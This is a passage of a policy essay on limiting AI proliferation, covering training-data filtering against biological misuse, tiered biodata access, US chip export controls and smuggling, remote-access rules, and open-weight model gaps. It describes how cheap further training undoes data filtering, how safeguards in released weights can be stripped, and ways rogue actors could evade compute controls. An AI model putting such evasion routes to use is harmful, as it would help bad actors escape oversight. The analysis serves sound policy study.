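This was a large improvement by the standards of the field, but it is not much of a barrier. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50.

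Filtering the training data gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find very hard to answer alone but trivial with a summary of a particular scientific paper. Given the summary, the filtered models did well. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, made models much worse at using the summary. No defence the researchers tried worked when a model was both trained further and given a relevant passage.

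O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a model that can search thousands of papers and explain how they fit together, as current models can.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never reads those documents doesn't learn the facts. But models pick up rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, from text throughout the training data, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text got mixed results. Teaching the filtered models false biology didn't help either, and often raised their scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

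These were small, weak models, and their developers stopped training once the unfiltered one got half the questions right on the original test. Nobody has published a comparable test on an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Such a model might work out some missing facts from ordinary biology, although evidence from models with up to about 5 billion parameters suggests otherwise, since filtering hurt the larger ones more.

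### The price of the missing text

If computing costs $50, the remaining obstacle is getting the text. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 documents. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 putting together the collection and a set of test questions. O'Brien and colleagues guess that collecting good material for an attack could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, which is too much for most individuals but not for a small group. The collection was deliberately a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material, which might be harder to assemble.

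The collection is tiny. The models read it twice in the course of those 300 million tokens, so it holds about 150 million, and at four bytes each

150 million × 4 bytes = 600 megabytes

A full pretraining corpus of 60 terabytes is about 100,000 times larger than a 600-megabyte dataset. The smaller dataset is much easier to guard, provided it isn't already public, but it is also easier to smuggle out.

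### Tiered access to new biological data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a group of biologists, lawyers and security researchers proposed guarding such data from the moment a laboratory produces it. They set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, where each level keeps the previous level's controls and adds more.

| Level | Data, in outline | Main control |
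|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Altered viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

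At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the environment instead of downloading the data, and the operators would check whatever comes out. If someone trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the operators would not release the weights. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

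The rules would cover only new data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using rules written by an independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Private laboratories would also have to comply, whereas many American research rules bind only those who take government money.

More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case to a broad scientific audience in the journal *Science*. The endorsement came before the detailed five-level scheme, so it doesn't show that the researchers support that scheme. Maiwald is an author of both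 the proposal and the protein experiment that supports it.

Others want similar tiers for the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI, a security think tank, that would require stricter checks on users of riskier biological tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when chatbots refuse biological questions, recommends removing the most dangerous content from pretraining data and giving verified scientists a second tier of access. It says nobody has yet set up such verification systematically for AI.

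Developers decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous, so some developers make their best guess. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access to the data, but not through anonymous, untraceable downloads.

### The objections from open science

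Open data lets scientists check one another's results and build on them quickly, whereas access committees have tended to be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the American committees that control human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists have found some of the decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. Their own plan therefore includes deadlines and appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to fund a shared platform for secure computing, which small laboratories could not afford.

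Outbreaks are the hardest case because researchers everywhere need data on the virus immediately, just when data on how it spreads may be most dangerous. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This seems right, but someone would have to make that decision within days, and data published during the emergency would stay public afterwards.

The scheme assumes that the most dangerous abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what viruses do, and that genetic sequences alone are not enough. This may be wrong, since some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, as the proposal concedes, and many sequences are public. If larger models become much better at this, controls on new measurements will protect less than their supporters hope. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives some reason to doubt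 that larger models will, arguing that biological tools will probably keep needing large datasets because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to do without them. A summary of the same report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

The rules would also need other countries. A laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements openly, and one publication is enough.

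### Checking what a model was trained on

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with any agreed ban on training on certain data. The paper is mainly about an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and reviewing training data is one of 28 mechanisms it covers. Developers would log their data, inspectors would confirm that the logged data produced the model, and software would then search the log for anything forbidden.

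The middle step is the weak one. Researchers have proposed methods for it, but Scher says they need more work before anyone can use them. The figures from *Deep Ignorance* suggest how hard this step could be. A developer who secretly added 300 million tokens to a run of 550 billion would lengthen it by less than 0.06%, which an inspector would struggle to notice from chip use.

Scher also suggests limits on ordinary data. An agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data, to stop anyone building a model that could automate AI research. Inspectors can recognise code more easily than they can judge whether a biology paper is dangerous. But code is widely available, so inspectors could enforce the cap only on chips they already monitor.

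Verification can keep a large, declared developer honest about the model it releases, but it can't show whether a rogue actor has retrained a downloaded copy. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day on two chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster as small as eight chips in the world.

### When withholding works

The evidence supports withholding data under fairly narrow conditions. The data should be new, so that no copies are in circulation, and expensive enough to produce that an actor who is refused can't easily make its own. Few people should hold it, so that there are few places to guard.

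| Data | New | Costly to produce | Few holders | Prospects for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | No | No | No | None |
| Published papers on biological threats | No | Moderately, to find and sort | No | Some delay, mostly for individuals |
| Virus sequences already online | No | Yes, but someone has already paid | No | Poor |
| Practice tasks written by experts | Often | Yes | A few sellers | Fair, if the sellers cooperate |
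| Future measurements of dangerous viruses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, until the first leak |

Filtering the papers and sequences out of training data is still worth doing. It is cheap, seems to reduce general ability only slightly, and stops users who don't know how to retrain a model. A small group with one competent programmer could undo the filtering if it could also find the right data.

Biological data that has yet to be collected is the closest thing in AI to fissile material. An individual or a gang could not produce it without a specialised laboratory and people who know how to run it, and could not download it if its first holders withheld it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that withholding it would also let developers release biological models with less worry about what data others will add to them.

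A sanctioned state is better placed to get the data. It may have its own virologists and laboratories, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could learn from a state's private datasets. The state's hackers could also target the few institutions that hold everyone else's data. Withholding data would only delay such a state, and for an unknown length of time.

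## Chips and rented computing power: the American controls

Computing power is the obvious candidate for AI's counterpart to uranium because chips, unlike datasets, cannot be copied. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions seem to have made computing more expensive in China, but they have not kept chips out. Smugglers have probably brought in several hundred thousand, and repeating a respectable training run from 2025 takes fewer than a thousand.

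### The comparison with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling AI through chips. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, which gives a fair idea of what a buyer could train. The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Very few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

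Sastry and colleagues also point out that controls on compute can miss a dangerous model if it is small and specialised, and that progress in chips and algorithms weakens any fixed limit over time.

Chips differ from fissile material in several other ways. Border detectors can pick up the radiation from plutonium, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics. A bomb uses up its uranium, while a chip can train one model after another for years. Its owner can also rent it to a different customer every hour, so an inspector who knows where a chip is may not know what it is being used for.

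Civilian use is also on a different scale. Estimates by Epoch AI imply that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 22 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, with nearly all of them doing ordinary commercial work. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be a tiny fraction of that total.

Finally, computing power has no natural equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. A group without enough plutonium cannot build a bomb, but a group with a tenth of the chips another developer would use can often train the same model if it is willing to wait ten times as long.

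### From the A100 to the H200

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Nvidia responded by making two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the restricted ones but fell outside the rule because they exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, closed this gap a year later. According to Moonshot's technical report, the company trained Kimi K2 on H800s.

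Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for it. The American government lifted that restriction in July, and the Chinese government then limited imports.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms for advanced chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the text of the rule, also added a control on the weights of some closed models. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

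In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200 chip to China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. BIS began considering licence applications case by case in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the new terms could permit exports of up to a million chips.

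Counting only these changes, the government tightened the rules four times and loosened them three times in a little over three years. Its aims conflict, because it wants American companies to sell chips around the world but also wants to keep the best chips from a rival. Governments have had some of the same trouble with nuclear exports, but there is no mass market for weapons-grade uranium.

### How many chips got through

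Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

The researchers reached it from two sides. On the export side they collected every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, discounted the doubtful ones, and then allowed for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

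smuggled chips = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody knows. Epoch's central guess of about 25% is based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases account for 150,000 chips, the total would be 600,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%.

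On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, whose sales ranged from a few hundred to many thousands of chips a year. This gave a middle figure of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and by a ChinaTalk analyst, are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the Center's and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's method.

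Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases that no court has decided. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China and implies that the true amount was much higher.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Reporters did for its chips roughly what nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's own count at the company's sites came to about 86,000:

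136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted for

More than a third of the chips were missing, whereas an inspector at a plutonium plant would investigate a gap of less than 1%. Epoch AI's range allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, notes that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries record goods that pass through a third port.

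### A smuggler in Texas

In one case, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

According to The Wire China, Hao Global's first purchase was 60 circuit boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board could hold up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina, drove them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

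If the boards were full, that order contained 480 chips. Epoch AI lists 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. A small company used a false statement and an ordinary courier to move enough chips to train a serious language model, whereas nuclear smugglers are mostly caught with grams of material.

The buyers in these cases had money and a legal market at home, since China does not prohibit the resale of chips that the United States restricts. A terrorist group would find it harder to place a $10.8 million order without drawing scrutiny. Russia is a closer match for a sanctioned state, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) covers smuggling of American technology to Russia as well as China.

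### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import chips can rent access to them in another country. For years this was mostly lawful. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent an H100 chip in Malaysia, even though it needed a licence to buy one.

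Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. A full pretraining corpus fits on three large disks, so carrying the data by hand is quite practical. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, one of its most advanced chips, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios, who made the accusation in a social-media post, called the training use only likely, and the post does not establish which chips trained Kimi K3 or how many there were.

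Kratsios also said that Moonshot had broken American export rules. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken those rules, but it is less clear whether renting the servers in Thailand would have, given the position BIS had taken since 2009.

In November, documents came to light about a different deal, inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports on Bloomberg's investigation of the documents, which describe an August 2026 contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. The records stopped mentioning Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them. Bloomberg could not establish whether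 anyone had obtained an export licence.

If the documents are genuine, the rental was worth $64.8 million, about four and a half times the American rate, for what would be 256 chips at eight to a server. Someone apparently judged the computing worth having even at this price, so in this case the export controls acted more like a heavy tax than a ban.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The government then extended the controls to rented computing power. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

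The main provision requires a chip supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

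The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks they are likely to be diverted. American companies are exempt there if they report their shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

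Enforcement will be difficult. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer with something to hide will rent through a company registered in another country. The chips are abroad, so American officials need foreign governments' help to inspect them. BIS says it may respond with import restrictions or new licence rules if governments tolerate evasion, which threatens friendly states such as Singapore.

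The US government is also divided. Treasury and National Security Council officials wrote the rule, not BIS, which has to enforce it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a dispute over Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in mid-2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to protect relations with China. Many members of Congress think the controls still have many loopholes. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed that the government track individual chips.

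Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the government's position on earlier rentals contestable and suggests that the industry consider commenting on the limit and on how operators must add up linked sites.

### Repeating Kimi K2 under the limit

The limit of 12,000,000 is easier to understand as a number of chips. Export rules measure a chip's performance roughly as

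performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,800 units. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. A data centre could rent that many to a single Chinese company and stay just within the limit, provided it rented none to any other customer the rule covers.

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 chips manage

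760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

The final training run of Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the cluster could repeat it in about 10 million seconds, or 115 days. That is 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The model's size and the amount of text come from Moonshot's own report. The rule of thumb used to calculate the total is reliable for a model trained mostly on short passages, as this one was. The share of peak speed is less certain. The price of $2 an hour for an H100 is low; Karpathy paid about $3 an hour to retrain GPT-2.

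| Assumption | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of peak speed, $2 per chip-hour | 115 days | $4.2 million |
| 30% of peak speed | 153 days | $5.6 million |
| 50% of peak speed | 92 days | $3.3 million |
| $3 per chip-hour | 115 days | $6.3 million |
| $9 per chip-hour, with the markup in the Qingyang documents | 115 days | $19 million |

These figures cover only the final run and exclude failed runs, experiments, post-training, and the salaries of people who can keep hundreds of chips working together for months. Even an actor with a published recipe such as *K2-Horizon* would need engineers who could tell why a run had gone wrong.

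The limit is much more restrictive for a leading model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that a developer first exceeded in early 2025, would take the same 760 chips more than ten years. So the rule could seriously hinder a Chinese company that relied on one foreign data centre to compete with the American leaders. It wouldn't stop someone from training a model like Kimi K2, but it wasn't written to do that.

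A company could also rent just under the limit at each of several sites. If one operator ran the sites as a unit, their computing power would count together. It is less clear whether rentals from unrelated operators would count together if one customer combined them.

### Cheaper training

The same level of ability takes less compute each year. The estimate that the requirement halves about every eight months comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who give a range of 5 to 14 months. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. If the trend has continued for the 17 months since then, matching it would now take

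$4.2 million ÷ 2^(17/8) ≈ $1 million

or between $0.4 million and $1.8 million across the range. The number of chips falls in the same proportion, from 760 to about 170 for a run of the same length.

This is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues used data up to 2023, mostly on how well models predict text, and a rogue actor would not have some of the later improvements, which are trade secrets. But the direction of the trend is hardly in doubt. The limit in the November rule is a fixed amount of computing power, so unless BIS keeps lowering it, the models that someone can train below it will keep getting better.

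The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, enough for more than 2,600 clusters at the BIS limit. Most of these chips went to very large customers who look after them, but officials trying to account for every cluster of that size have more to find each year.

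### Chinese chips

American controls on chips work only as long as the alternatives are worse. According to Epoch AI, export controls on manufacturing equipment make it expensive for Chinese chipmakers to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, though they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

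SemiAnalysis is more impressed by how many chips China could make. It forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Huawei's AI chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of their main silicon pieces a year, but some of it will go to phones and other products. Finished AI chips need fast memory, which American rules also restrict.

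Slow chips would hinder a company trying to catch up with the leaders more than a state that wanted one capable model. The state could make up for slower chips by buying more of them, if China would sell them. Kroenig's point about nuclear exports also applies to chips. An input can be kept from others only while everyone who has it wants to withhold it. American export law gives China no reason to withhold its chips, though China has its own reasons to keep powerful AI from terrorists and unstable neighbours.

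### Training across several sites

Large training runs normally take place in one building because the chips have to exchange results constantly. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to reduce this:

1. Each site gets its own copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. The sites train separately for several hundred steps.
3. They send one another the changes to their weights and take the average.
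4. Every site updates its copy with the average and starts again.

In tests on small models with eight groups of chips, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

That would make a large difference for Kimi K2. Moonshot adjusted the model's weights about 230,000 times, once for every 67 million tokens. In a run of 115 days, each adjustment, or step, takes 43 seconds. A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes, and sending them within one step would require a connection of about 370 gigabits a second. Sending them once every 500 steps would allow about six hours and require only three-quarters of a gigabit a second, a speed available in many homes.

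In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips across three continents. Training it took about a fiftieth of the compute used for Kimi K2. Larger models are harder to train this way because each site has to hold the whole model in memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need a few hundred H100s at each site, or more complicated software.

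Distributed training weakens the assumption that inspectors can find a training run by looking for one large building. Four sites with 190 H100s each would use perhaps 250 kilowatts per site, which is ordinary for a small factory. But distributed training does not let anyone build a leading model from home gaming computers.

### Whom the controls stop

RAND's budget for one operation by each kind of actor gives a rough idea of how much training that actor could afford at $2 per chip-hour.

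| Kind of rogue actor | Budget | Share of Kimi K2's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Small group or criminal organisation | up to $1 million | 24% |
| Sanctioned state | $10 million | 240% |

The controls are a real obstacle for a sanctioned state that wants to train a leading model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in four months would take about 25,000 H100s, up to 14 times as many chips as Hsu's operation smuggled. The run would cost around $140 million at American prices, and more than $600 million with the markup in the Qingyang documents. The cluster would also draw about 35 megawatts, which foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing. Each purchase gives someone another chance to inform on the buyer, as happened to the Khan network's customers.

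A state that already buys forbidden goods through front companies could obtain the several hundred chips and the money needed for a training run the size of Kimi K2's. The main obstacle would be people. Chinese companies succeeded under the controls with large teams of experienced researchers, investors, and a home market where dealers sold restricted chips openly. Their record shows that a shortage of chips would probably not be what stopped Iran or North Korea, but it doesn't show that either country could do the same.

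These rules mostly do not cover criminal organisations and terrorist groups. The November rule applies to companies from particular countries and to large amounts of computing power, while a gang could rent 170 chips in the name of an ordinary business almost anywhere. If training costs have fallen as fast as the trend suggests, a gang with a million dollars could now pay for a run that matched Kimi K2. It would need to get the run right the first time, and people with the skill to do that can earn a great deal legally. Hijacking other people's cloud accounts, as criminals do to mine cryptocurrency, would save the rent, but the owners would very likely notice four months of heavy use.

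A small group has the same problem with fewer people, and an individual could not afford even 1% of the training run. Ten thousand dollars would pay for retraining GPT-2 more than a hundred times, but price alone keeps an individual from training a capable model, so export controls add no further barrier. These smaller actors have little reason to try, since Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.

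## Open-weight models: downloading instead of training

A rogue actor who downloads a model doesn't need the data or chips used to train it. The strongest open-weight model so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which a household connection of one gigabit per second can download in about three and a half hours.

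Running a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one. It takes 2 operations per token for each parameter in use, so writing a billion tokens with Kimi K2 takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training Kimi K2 took more than 46,000 times as many.

Controls on data and large training runs can affect which models are available to download, but they don't restrict anyone from downloading those models. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) warned early that AI policy rested on a "Big Compute" assumption that dangerous models come only from large, visible clusters. Kembery expected five developments to undermine this assumption, including open-weight models.

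### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high:

gap = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

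Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and had reached 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

Other measurements give larger gaps. The two general figures after Raschka's in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The October hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also written for Epoch AI. The July figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Chinese company Zhipu makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

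| What the tests measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | average of the best | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | best available | about 7 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A long attack on a simulated company network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
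| Hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses much the same method as Raschka, found DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind on a general index. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind. In the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking among the models of its time.

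That network had about 20 machines, and the full attack took 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan, and it treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the 70 short tasks.

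The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public, since developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The public figures probably understate how far behind open models are.

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models also depend on what counts as the closed frontier. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. The frontier also jumps whenever a company releases a model, so a few points on an index can shift an estimate by weeks.

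Most of these comparisons also measure a closed model's full abilities, which may exceed what the public can use. When CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, it compared the model with American ones whose safeguards it had switched off. The public versions of those models have safeguards on. For a criminal whose requests the closed model would refuse, the best open model may already be the best one available, however many months it trails the closed one.

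Evidence on biology is more limited. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind the leading closed models on both biological tasks and hacking.

### What it costs to run one

Running a model at a useful speed takes chips with enough fast memory to hold all the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 19 of them just to hold its weights. Moonshot recommended 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, the model from which K3.1 Pro was further trained. GLM-5.3 is much smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, which fit comfortably on one server with eight H100s.

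The table assumes four bits per parameter and a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The purchase prices assume about $22,500 per chip, which is what the smuggler Alan Hao Hsu's company paid Lenovo, and exclude the cost of the rest of the server.

| Model | Memory for the weights | H100 chips | Rent per day | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.5 terabytes | 64 | $4,600 | $1.4 million |
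| GLM-5.3 | 160 gigabytes | 8 | $580 | $180,000 |

An individual with the $10,000 budget RAND assumes could rent enough chips to run GLM-5.3 for about 17 days, or Kimi K3.1 Pro for two. A small group could buy the chips for GLM-5.3. A sanctioned state could buy the chips for either model, and the 64 needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro are a small fraction of the 1,776 that reached China in Hsu's case.

Most people who use open-weight models pay a company that runs the model for many customers at once. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, someone renting 64 chips would have to produce 460 million tokens a day to break even. A rogue actor who runs a private copy is therefore mostly paying for secrecy. Even secrecy may not require private chips, because any company may host an open-weight model,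 and a customer can look for the host that asks the fewest questions.

A large model can run from ordinary computer memory, but slowly. For every token, the machine has to read all the parameters in use, which for Kimi K2 at four bits per parameter is 16 gigabytes. A workstation that reads 200 gigabytes a second would write about 12 tokens a second, or roughly a million a day. That is fast enough to answer questions, but slow for an agent that has to try thousands of things.

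In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer in spring 2027 should be able to run a model that does about as well on general tests as the leading models of spring 2026. I expect small models to take longer to catch up at hacking, given the gaps described above. They can also store fewer obscure facts, though they can look some of them up.

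### Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Four months later Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and presented it as an alternative to such restricted access. Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security firms tested the model, then released them for anyone to use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over how people used the model after that. Anyone with the skill to retrain a model can remove the safeguards in its released weights.

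The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China used GLM-5.3 as a main example in their November report. They cite a finding by researchers at Anthropic, an American developer, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, five months after Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

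Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its assessment alone would not be conclusive. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.3 separately in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. That comparison covers only open-weight models, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. In July CAISI had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

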